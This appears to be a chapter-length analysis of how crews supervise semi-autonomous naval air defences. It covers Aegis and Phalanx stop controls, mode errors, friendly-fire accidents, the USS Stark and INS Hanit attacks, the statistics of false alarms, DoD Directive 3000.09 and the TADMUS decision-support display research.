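The controls for stopping an engagement act at different points between the decision to engage and the impact. A supervisor who chooses the wrong one may prevent the next launch without stopping the missile already in flight.

*Army of None* describes the Aegis firing key, called the fire inhibit switch, as a physical cut-out that disables the ship's weapons unless someone has inserted the key and turned it. This is a strong safeguard against software that fires by mistake, because it does not depend on the software. However, a captain who turns the key off to save one friendly aircraft also disables the ship's defence against everything else. In automatic operation the crew has to turn the key on in advance, so doing so does not approve any individual shot.

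"Hold fire" has two meanings. On Phalanx, it is a control that stops the gun from firing while the system keeps searching and tracking. In long-standing American air defence vocabulary, it is an emergency order to stop firing on a target and destroy any missiles already in flight. "Cease fire" in the same vocabulary means to stop firing but keep tracking, and missiles in flight may continue to the target. An officer who has just recognised a friendly aircraft may think the two phrases are interchangeable, but saying "cease fire" instead of "hold fire" can be fatal to the pilot if a missile is already in flight.

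Breaking an engagement cancels the action against one track and leaves the ship free to fire at others. Before launch, it is the most precise control. After launch, its effect depends on the weapon. The classic Standard Missile-2 receives course corrections from the ship and, in the final phase of flight, homes on the reflection of a radar beam that the ship points at the target. If the ship removes the beam early enough, the missile has nothing to home on. A missile with its own radar or heat seeker may be able to continue its attack without the ship.

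| Control | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Firing key turned off | Blocks all weapons on the circuit, including those the ship needs | No effect on a missile in flight |
| Hold fire | Stops new shots while tracking continues | As an order, calls for the destruction of missiles in flight; as a gun control, cannot affect rounds already fired |
| Cease fire | Stops new shots while tracking continues | Missiles in flight continue |
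| Break engage | Cancels one engagement | May defeat a missile that still needs the ship's guidance |

An interceptor flying at 900 m/s takes about 22 s to reach an aircraft it will meet 20 km away. If the supervisor realises 10 s after launch that the engagement is a mistake, and the crew needs 5 s to pass on the order and work the control, 7 s remain for the control to have an effect. At 5 km, the interceptor arrives after 5.6 s, before the supervisor has realised the mistake. Phalanx keeps firing until the crew stops it, at about 50 rounds a second in early versions and 75 in later ones, and the crew cannot recall rounds already fired.

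These calculations start when someone operates a control, but a shouted order has no effect until the right operator hears and accepts it. On USS Gettysburg in 2024, calls to cease fire went unheeded. A stop control within the supervisor's reach removes those steps, but it also makes it easier for one person to cancel a defence that the ship needs. A control that stops a single engagement is therefore a better candidate for this position than one that disables every weapon.

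### Mode error

A mode error occurs when a person does the right thing for a mode that the system is not in. Sarter and Woods (1995) argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that each added mode gives operators one more thing to keep track of. Keeping track is harder when a system can change mode without a direct command.

Mode confusion is suspected in the crash of an Airbus A320 that flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. In that mode, the same control commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, several times too steep. The display showed "33" where the crew would have expected "3.3". Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with all four digits.

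The Patriot system is a closer parallel to a ship. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile. According to *Army of None*, the commander ordered the launchers brought to ready in preparation for a possible shot. But the system was in its automatic firing mode, and only the launchers' standby status had kept it from firing. Once they were ready, it fired two missiles without a further order. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

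The order to get ready would have been sensible in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire. A display that showed "automatic" in one place and "standby" in another could have been accurate without making that consequence clear. A warning such as "these launchers will fire when ready" would have made it explicit.

On ships, the opposite error is just as dangerous. A supervisor who believes the close-in gun is in automatic mode may wait for it to fire while it is in standby or under a hold-fire. On Vincennes, the working gun was both in automatic mode and under a hold-fire, so the captain could not have known from either indication alone what the gun would do. The labels add to the risk because "manual" means choosing the target personally on Aegis but approving a target the gun has selected on Phalanx. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires manuals to set out what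 the combat system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, but an officer in a fight needs that information on the console.

### Three Phalanx accidents

Phalanx has hit friendly ships and aircraft several times. In three well-known cases, it behaved roughly as expected given its mode and radar data.

On 10 October 1989, during an exercise off the American east coast, the Phalanx gun on the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso hit a target drone. As the wreckage fell towards the sea, it still met the gun's criteria for a threat, and the gun fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The sensor was tracking a real object, so it had not failed. The main failure was in the automatic mode, whose criteria covered the target's motion but not the presence of a friendly ship behind it. People had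 also let the exercise proceed with Iwo Jima within reach of stray rounds. The only remaining safeguard was for someone to hold fire in the few seconds while the drone fell.

The second accident happened during the Silkworm attack of February 1991. The battleship Missouri released chaff while the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx in an automatic mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the battleship. Nobody died. The sensor had failed to distinguish chaff from a missile, and in automatic mode the gun fired before a person could correct the error. Missouri's use of chaff was a reasonable precaution, and so was Jarrett's use of automatic mode, because a gun that waited for approval might have fired too late to stop a real Silkworm.

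Human error was more prominent in the third case. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer JDS Yugiri was to fire at a target towed by a U.S. Navy A-6E Intruder. The ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire while the aircraft was still in the gun's engagement zone. The radar could measure the motion of the aircraft and the target, but those measurements could not show which one the officer wanted to hit.

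An approval step would not have saved the Intruder, because a person did approve the firing. It might have saved Missouri from Jarrett's rounds, but it would have slowed the defence against the missile. On El Paso, it could have helped only if the operator had recognised that the drone was already destroyed and that Iwo Jima lay in the line of fire. Blocking the gun from firing on bearings where a friendly ship is within reach of its rounds would better address the accidents of 1989 and 1991. The block would also leave a gap through which a real missile could come, so the supervisor would need to see that the block was active and be able to lift it.

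### U.S. Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and rank them and time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is operator-supervised if an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". By these definitions, Aegis is semi-autonomous in semi-auto mode. Aegis in auto-special and Phalanx in automatic mode are operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

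Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new definition of an autonomous weapon dropped the word "human" before "operator". The glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the change did not let one machine supervise another.

The directive requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly indicating which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Interfaces must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The requirements for understandability and status feedback address mode error almost exactly, because a Patriot display that met them would have made clear that readiness led directly to launch.

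The requirements, however, contain no numerical limits, such as a maximum time for stopping an engagement or a minimum rate at which operators must identify the mode correctly. The phrase "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" implies that a stop control must work in time, but a programme office must decide what "in time" means for a gun that fires 75 rounds a second. The testing rules are a little more specific. When a software change creates a new operating state, testers must examine how the system behaves in it, as directed by the Pentagon's testing office.

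The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, an Army officer who worked on defence against drones, said existing policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". A captain who sets the rules and activates auto-special can be exercising the judgement the policy requires.

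A Pentagon directive normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they select only materiel as targets. Materiel means equipment rather than people, and Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, includes aircraft in his examples of materiel. The exemption therefore does not exclude automatic fire at a crewed aircraft.

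Exempt systems must still meet the interface requirements, but they are not subject to the senior review, in which officials must verify before fielding that the interface is understandable and gives proper feedback. The ordinary acquisition process therefore has to catch a poor design. One argument for the exemption is that a slow review of a ship's last defence could also lead to deaths. The directive covers both risks by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. It states that this does not mean removing all risk by never engaging targets.

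The 2023 revision also changed where the supervisor may be. The Department of Defense had previously allowed supervised autonomous weapons for the onboard defence of "manned platforms". The new text adds networked defence and the protection of uncrewed vessels. Scharre observes that the Pentagon could now put a system such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval, and that this exemption is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. A supervisor ashore or on another ship can stop such a system only while the communications link works. The older text barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 text has no separate rule against this, although a weapon that selected new targets by itself would no longer fit its definition of semi-autonomous.

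The directive is likely to change again. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on national security and AI. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), it orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes an instruction that the military's AI systems must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording would allow both a mode in which the operator approves each shot and one in which the system fires unless the operator vetoes it.

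Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision to the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisages a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while a human monitors. This points towards a veto role for the human. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Phalanx has autonomously selected and struck targets in automatic mode for decades, but it uses fixed criteria that the official may not have counted as AI.

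## Warnings that are missed and defences left on standby

Captains sometimes keep the close-in gun out of automatic mode so that it cannot fire at a friendly aircraft. The gun then stops a real missile only if someone notices the attack and acts in time. Missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark in 1987 and the Israeli corvette INS Hanit in 2006 while defences that might have engaged them were on standby. Both crews had information that pointed to an attack, but neither fired at the missiles.

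### The attack on USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the frigate Stark was patrolling international waters in the central Persian Gulf. An Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it, apparently by mistake. Both hit, killing 37 sailors.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released a redacted copy of his report. The House Armed Services Committee held its own inquiry but interviewed only enlisted sailors. A 1988 article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares the two reports and adds details about the radar warnings.

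Stark's watch team knew about the Mirage for more than an hour before the attack. An American radar aircraft was tracking it. The destroyer USS Coontz relayed the track by data link and repeatedly reported that the jet was flying a ship attack profile. At about 20:15 Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch it closely.

| Local time | Events |
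|---|---|
| 20:50 | The close-in gun's operator goes to the toilet. Nobody tells Moncrief. |
| 20:55 | Brindel, on the bridge, asks why Stark's own radar does not show the jet. An operator changes the radar's range setting. |
| 20:58 | The radar detects the jet about 70 miles away. Brindel has just left for his cabin. |
| 21:02 | An operator tells Moncrief that the jet will pass within 4 nautical miles. The jet's radar locks on to Stark for several seconds. |
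| 21:03 | With the jet 43 nautical miles away, an operator asks to send a radio warning. Moncrief replies, "No, wait". |
| 21:05 | The jet turns towards Stark at 32.5 nautical miles. Nobody notices. |
| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile from 22.5 nautical miles. A lookout sees a bright light, which the crew takes for a surface contact. Moncrief notices the turn and sends for Brindel, but nobody can find him. |
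| 21:08 | The jet fires again, and its radar locks on again. Stark sends two radio warnings. A sailor goes outside to arm the chaff launchers, which takes about 45 seconds. |
| 21:09 | The lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report does not reach Moncrief. The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later. |

The first hit came about eleven minutes after the crew's own radar first detected the jet, four minutes after the jet turned and two minutes after the launch. Brindel said afterwards that there had been no time to switch the gun to automatic. That seemed more plausible when the Pentagon estimated the launch distance at 11 to 12 miles, because a missile travelling at 300 m/s covers 12 nautical miles in 74 s but takes 139 s to cover 22.5.

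Time ran short because the watch team did almost nothing to prepare the weapons during the first nine minutes. Moncrief and the others assumed the jet would fly past and were getting ready to record details for a routine report. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, came in on administrative business about five minutes before the hit and did not ask what was happening. He was sitting at the weapons control console and had to get up when another officer needed it.

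Their assumption had some basis, because Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships without ever attacking an American warship. But intelligence messages had warned of an indiscriminate attack, and the day before, Brindel had attended a briefing on recent Iraqi flights.

### The muted alarm and the gun on standby

Stark's radar-warning receiver, the SLQ-32, detects radars pointed at the ship, including the small seeker radar in a missile's nose. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, calls it the Navy's primary electronic warfare system for protecting ships against missiles. The main operator had switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles. He later said it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals.

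The alarm might not have sounded even if it hadn't been muted. Neither operator saw a missile symbol on the screen, and specialists say that symbol is extremely hard to mistake. The receiver's library of Exocet signals may have been flawed or out of date, or one of the operators may have missed the symbol. The muted alarm also doesn't explain why the crew did so little about the Mirage's own radar, which the receiver detected twice.

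The Navy found that the close-in gun was in standby throughout. Yet Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept it in manual, because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The gun would have recommended firing in manual but not in standby. Unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* were troubled that the gun had given no alarm even in manual. Its being in standby may explain why it gave none.

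Moncrief and Brindel also understood the ship's readiness differently. Moncrief believed it was in "Condition III White", while Brindel believed it was in "Condition III Yellow", a higher state in which the weapons control console should have been ready for use. A display showing the set condition and each weapon's mode could have exposed this difference before the jet arrived.

### Could Stark have stopped the missiles?

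Three days earlier, another Iraqi Mirage had come within 39 miles of Coontz. The crew radioed the pilot, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. All these steps were reversible, and none would have hurt an innocent pilot. If Stark's crew had begun the same preparations when the operator asked to send a warning, they would have had about six minutes to complete them. The Coontz case doesn't show whether such preparations stop missiles, because that pilot never turned towards the ship.

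Sharp concluded that Stark could have defended itself without taking the first hit if the crew had used its combat system properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The House committee concluded more cautiously, in a passage quoted by Time, that the crew could have done more to make a hit less likely but could not have ruled one out. Brindel admitted deficiencies in the watch but mainly blamed the radars and electronics, the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reported.

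The committee's view fits the evidence best. The missiles came in near the edge of the gun's blind zone, and the ship never turned to give the gun a clear shot. The automatic tracker for the air-search radar was out of order. The gun had an intermittent fault, and the crew had not test-fired it since March, partly because they wrongly believed they needed an approved gunnery area. In trials off Puerto Rico three days before the attack, a ship of Stark's class sometimes lost track of simulated Exocets. Turning the ship and switching on the gun would have improved the odds, but nobody can say by how much.

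### INS Hanit

On 14 July 2006, early in Israel's war with Hezbollah, Hanit was patrolling about 16 km off Beirut when a C-802 anti-ship missile fired from the shore hit its stern and killed four sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) lists the ship's defences as 64 Barak short-range missiles, a Phalanx gun, chaff, decoys and jammers.

Greenberg reported in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* that the Israeli military's inquiry found an officer had switched off some of these defences about an hour earlier without telling the captain. The staff had also decided not to tell the captain about a fault in one of the main radars. The possibility that Hezbollah had such missiles had come up as early as 2003, and an officer raised it again on the morning of the attack, but the navy considered the threat imaginary.

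Press accounts disagree about which defences were off and why. The Jerusalem Post wrote that a senior officer had deactivated Barak. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship*, quoting Defense News, blamed an electronic warfare officer who had put active defences on standby. According to Globes, the navy's missile ships were on standby anyway, because nobody had defined a missile threat in advance. According to Greenberg, in *Inquiry*, the navy said a day after the attack that it had left automatic interception off because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. Perhaps the navy kept automatic interception off as policy and the officer then lowered the ship's readiness further, but none of these accounts establishes that.

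It is also disputed whether Hanit could have stopped the missile. According to The Jerusalem Post, the inquiry panel thought that the crew should have stopped it. The navy's chief, David Ben Bashat, disagreed, because two other ships had detected the missile and taken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. By his account, a crew would have struggled to recognise the missile. An automatic system would not have needed the crew to recognise it, but if the system could not tell the missile from the jets either, it might have fired on both.

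Carlson, in *Attack on INS Hanit!*, reconstructed the missile's path from photographs of the damage. He concluded that it came from directly astern, where the ship's own superstructure would have blocked the Phalanx gun even in automatic mode. Barak would have had only a brief chance to intercept it, and only in automatic mode. At the speed he gives, Mach 0.8 to 0.9, the missile covered 16 km in less than a minute. Globes reported that operators had only 20 seconds to realise what it was, close to the 18 seconds in the earlier example of a missile launched from a shore 15 km away.

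### Why operators mute alarms

The Stark operator's complaint about his alarm is what one would expect when real missiles are rare. Suppose a receiver picks up 100,000 radar signals, of which 100 come from real missile seekers. The alarm sounds for 99 per cent of the seekers, but also for 2 per cent of the other signals.

| Source of the signal | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
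| Missile seeker | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Anything else | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

The alarm sounds 2,097 times, and 99 of those alarms (4.7 per cent) are real. An operator who stops other work for every alarm does so needlessly about 20 times out of 21. Yet the alarm classifies 98 per cent of all signals correctly, so it could do well in a test that measured only overall accuracy.

In general, if p is the share of signals that come from seekers, h the share of seekers that set off the alarm and f the share of other signals that do, the share of alarms that are real is

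ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

Catching every seeker would raise the share of real alarms only from 4.7 to 4.8 per cent. To make half the alarms real, designers would have to cut f from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The share also depends heavily on how common seekers are. On a quiet patrol where 1 signal in 100,000 is a seeker, about 1 alarm in 2,000 is real. In a raid where 1 signal in 10 is a seeker, 85 per cent of alarms are real.

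After an alarm, the probability of a missile is 4.7 per cent, far below the one-in-three threshold for firing in the earlier example, so the alarm alone doesn't justify firing. But a missile is 47 times as likely after an alarm as before it, which easily justifies a few seconds of checking. Muting the alarm spares the operator about 20 useless checks for each useful one, but it also removes the useful check, which could save the ship.

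### Experiments on false alarms

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how people react after a false alarm. Volunteers expected an electric shock, learned that the experimenter had cancelled it, and then faced the same threat again. Their heart rate and skin conductance, two physical signs of fear, rose less the second time. But less fear does not necessarily mean a slower or poorer response, and a calm operator may even work better.

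In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. An operator who did the same with the alarm in the example, and could not tell true alarms from false ones, would respond to fewer than 5 of the 100 seekers. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the reliabilities tested in the experiment.

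An aid that misses some events may harm performance less than one that raises false alarms. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students perform a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. False alarms reduced overall performance more than misses did. They made participants less ready to act on an alarm and less willing to trust the aid when it was silent. Misses seemed to affect only participants' trust in the aid when it was silent.

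Field evidence is more reassuring. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned American controllers of possible collisions. About 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded because they had already seen the conflict on radar.

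A warship's operator often cannot check an alarm as easily as the controllers could, because a sea-skimming missile may appear on the warning receiver before it appears on radar. The example alarm is also false 95 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the controllers' alarms. The controllers' record therefore offers little reassurance about Stark's alarm, but it does suggest that operators can tolerate more false alarms if they have a quick way to check them against independent evidence.

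### Attention during long watches

Attention can also fade when no warning sounds. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one each second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times in each half-hour of the two-hour test.

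Participants missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the last. Most of the decline came early, so shortening a four-hour watch to two would recover little of it. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the decline. A telephone message midway through the session asking the participant to do better also restored performance for a while.

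On Stark, Moncrief had been on watch for over an hour when the jet turned towards the ship, and an operator had been tracking it continuously for about four minutes. Missing that turn loosely resembles missing one of Mackworth's double steps, but a watch team talks, moves about and has several tasks, all of which can help to keep people alert. Moncrief had also decided that the jet was harmless, and a rested officer with the same belief might have missed the turn too. Software that announced "track 2202 has turned towards the ship" would have helped whether the cause was reduced alertness or that belief.

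### Remedies and the false engagements they risk

A graded alarm uses different signals for weak and strong evidence. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), found that people could use these signals to divide their attention better without a noticeable increase in workload.

Suppose the receiver in the example gives a quiet tone when it alone responds and an urgent one when a second, independent sensor also responds. The second sensor responds to 90 per cent of the seekers that set off the receiver and to 5 per cent of the harmless signals that do. The urgent tone then sounds for about 89 seekers and 100 harmless signals, so 47 per cent of urgent alarms are real. Another 10 seekers produce only the quiet tone, which operators may learn to ignore.

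Officers may mistake the urgent tone for an identification. When it sounds, the chance that the contact is hostile is 47 per cent. This exceeds the one-in-three threshold, so a captain who followed that rule would fire each time, and slightly more than half the shots would be false engagements. The figure also assumes that the two sensors err independently, but a friendly jet flying home fast and low with its radar on could trigger both.

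Another remedy is to let operators silence an alarm only if the system records that they did so and shows this to the tactical action officer. The silence could also expire after ten minutes. On Stark, Moncrief would have seen that the missile warning had no sound. If the same rule had applied to weapon modes on Hanit, the captain would have seen that the defences were off.

Records would not fix a nuisance alarm or teach people to use their equipment. Navy Times (2019) describes such a problem on USS Fitzgerald, a destroyer that collided with a merchant ship in 2017. The crew left automatic tracking off on one radar because they believed it caused trouble and didn't want to "mess it up". A rule that forced troublesome functions back on would not have solved that, and with the example alarm it would also bring back 20 false alarms for every 1,000 signals. During a tense watch, one of these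 might coincide with a friendly aircraft's approach and make it look like an attack. Turning the volume down but leaving a flashing symbol on two people's screens carries less of this risk.

The system could also activate defences automatically under set conditions. On Stark, it could have alerted the crew to man every weapon station at the first radar lock-on, seven minutes before the hit, and switched the gun from standby to manual when the jet turned, four minutes before the hit. Neither step would have fired a weapon. With remote arming of the chaff, the sailor would not have had to go outside, though chaff can mislead a friendly ship's gun, as it did when Jarrett hit Missouri in 1991.

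Switching the gun straight to automatic would do more against a missile that leaves 20 seconds for recognition, but it would endanger friendly aircraft much more. If the gun had switched whenever an Iraqi jet flew a ship attack profile nearby, it could have become active during many harmless flights. Without IFF, it might then have fired at a friendly aircraft coming in low. The conditions for automatic fire should therefore include evidence of the missile itself, such as a seeker signal and a small, fast, low object on the same bearing. Off Beirut, where other ships' crews had mistaken the missile for returning jets, even that rule would have been safe only if the sensors could distinguish the missile from a jet.

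## Displays redesigned for air-defence decisions

A crew can misjudge an aircraft even when its screens show every relevant fact, because officers still have to find, remember and compare the facts. The U.S. Navy's Tactical Decision-Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS), which also ran the stress and training experiment, designed displays to reduce that work. Its researchers recorded the errors that officers made with ordinary displays, built a prototype to prevent those errors and tested it in a simulator.

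### Errors in a simulated combat information centre

Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe pilot sessions with ten teams in a San Diego laboratory, where six linked personal computers simulated the consoles of an Aegis cruiser. Each team had about an hour and a half of briefing and training, then played three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. In each, one or more aircraft of uncertain origin approached and did not answer warnings. The aircraft flew away at the end, as most real ones do. This left no right or wrong outcome, so the researchers judged how the teams reached their decisions.

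Expert observers listed 148 errors, about five per run. In 33 cases a team lost track of the overall situation, and 18 of these came in a single scenario. In 21 cases nobody acted on information from a colleague, and in 15 the team was slow to notice or respond to an important aircraft. Teams issued standard warnings late ten times and too early twice. During one scenario, people repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number in reports and orders when they meant an aircraft they had declared hostile.

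The tally probably overstates how often crews make such errors at sea. Teams seemed to improve from one scenario to the next, and Hutchins and Kowalski attributed some of the errors to the artificial laboratory setting.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers made errors of memory and judgement in further baseline tests. Officers recalled track 7003 as 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or attributed one aircraft's actions to another. An operator on Vincennes had made the second mistake in 1988, when he reported that the climbing airliner was descending. Officers also kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later, or judged it by old intelligence and by how similar tracks had behaved.

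Air-defence officers easily forget details about contacts because they have so many to remember. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, estimate that an officer with complete data would use about twelve variables to judge one contact. For five suspicious contacts, that would mean 60 values, many of them changing, and an officer can rarely identify a contact from only two or three values.

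### The six modules of the prototype

The prototype was a screen for the captain and the tactical action officer. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison divide it into six modules. The upper half holds the track summary, track history and response manager, which support a quick decision on whether to fire at one aircraft. The modules in the lower half support slower analysis and help officers keep watch on everything else.

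| Module | What it shows | Mental task it relieves |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | The selected track's position, course, speed and altitude, clearly labelled, with the software's threat assessment | Searching a dense read-out |
| Track history | A graph of the track's past movements, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Remembering old values and comparing them with new ones |
| Response manager | The planned actions, when each is useful, and which the team has taken | Remembering what to do and how long remains |
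| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the threat assessment, and the assumptions behind it | Thinking of other explanations and noticing missing data |
| Comparison to normal values | Whether each of eight features fits a threat or a non-threat | Matching the track against remembered examples |
| Track priority list and alerts | Contacts that need attention, in order of urgency, with the latest alert and next action | Keeping other aircraft in mind while studying one |

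The response manager draws each action as a bar along a range scale, and a pointer marks the track's current range. Suppose a ship's orders call for a radio warning between 40 and 20 nautical miles and for chaff to be ready between 25 and 12. When an aircraft is at 22 miles, the pointer lies on both bars, near the end of the first. If the aircraft is closing at 480 knots, the team has 15 seconds left to issue the warning. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) examined a later version, whose listed actions included switching the close-in gun to automatic, a step that Stark's crew never took.

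The comparison module can save the officer from having to ask the electronic warfare operator about radar emissions. If the officer moves the cursor over the entry for radar emissions, the screen might show a Cyrano IV radar, link it to an F-1 aircraft and list Exocet as the threat.

The basis for assessment module is the one aimed most directly at preventing false engagements. When the software labels a track a threat, the module shows the evidence for that label, the evidence against it and the assumptions behind it. The supporting evidence might be that the track came from a hostile country and has not answered the radio. The counter-evidence might be that it is climbing along an air route. One assumption might be that it carries a weapon, which the captain could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look. Officers see the contrary evidence without having to ask for it.

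The designers did not want software that only told officers what to do. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish command displays, which give an instruction, from status displays, which give the facts behind it. An officer who sees only "engage" has to work out why. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before firing. In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) sorted the experienced officers he interviewed into "analysts", "validaters" and "reluctant users", which suggests that one layout will not suit everyone.

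The prototype's software nevertheless ranks the tracks and labels each a threat or a non-threat. An officer who reads only the label is using the prototype as a simple classifier, no matter how much evidence the screen shows below it.

### One climb shown in three ways

As a rough rule, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly say that an aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat, one below 10,000 feet is more of a concern, and altitudes in between are hard to interpret. An airliner climbing through 11,000 feet at 1,800 feet a minute, about six minutes after take-off, would be in that middle range.

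A console that shows only "11,000" puts the airliner near the worrying end of that range. To find out whether it is climbing, the officer must read the number, wait, read it again and subtract. If the read-out shows 11,150 five seconds later, an officer who has been interrupted and remembers the first value as 11,900 will conclude that the aircraft has dropped 750 feet, a dive of 9,000 feet a minute.

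An upward arrow beside the altitude number shows that the aircraft is climbing, so the operator does not have to remember earlier readings. The arrow does not show how fast the aircraft is climbing or whether it was diving a minute ago.

A line showing altitude over time also shows the earlier part of the flight. The officer sees a steady rise from the ground, which is how an airliner normally departs. The officer can also extend the line to see that the aircraft will pass 20,000 feet in about five minutes. If the aircraft levels off or descends, the change will stand out against the earlier climb.

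However, a history line is slow to reveal a new dive. One early version that Rummel showed to officers covered 40,000 feet and 12 minutes. If that graph were 10 cm square, an aircraft diving at 3,000 feet a minute would move the line down by only 2.5 mm in 20 seconds. An arrow that responds within a few seconds would already point down. It therefore makes sense to show both, as the second version of the prototype did. Its track profile plots altitude against distance from the ship and replays the track's movements whenever an officer selects it.

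Neither the arrow nor the line helps an officer who has selected the wrong track, because each will accurately show another aircraft's movements. The line can reveal that the system has swapped two tracks, since the altitude may jump from 11,000 to 3,000 feet between updates, which no aircraft can do. The arrow and the line also cannot identify an airliner, because fighters climb after take-off too.

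The trend arrow is a simple feature, but the Navy was slow to provide it. In 1996, eight years after Vincennes shot down the airliner, Morrison and colleagues described it as unique to their prototype.

### How the prototype performed

Kelly, Hutchins and Morrison tested the first version in 1996 with eight teams of experienced officers. The scenarios were crowded peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous aircraft and little time. Each team played two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, in a balanced order. Observers checked once a minute whether the captain and the tactical action officer were attending to the prototype, and they were in 66 per cent of the checks.

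Morrison and colleagues report the main results. Each standardised difference in the table is the t value divided by the square root of the number of paired comparisons, which the paper's degrees of freedom imply is 16.

| Measure | With the prototype | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early and midway | More | p < 0.05 at both points |
| Critical contacts named late | About the same | No significant difference |
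| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More | p < 0.05 |
| Warnings and radar illumination | No difference | None |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer | t = 2.16, p < 0.05; 0.54 standard deviations |
| Share of talk about critical contacts | Slightly more | t = 0.96, not significant; 0.24 standard deviations |

When a team names a critical contact early, the captain still has most of the options. Five independent experts, not the teams, had decided which contacts were critical. The gains with the prototype came despite the officers having far more practice with their usual displays.

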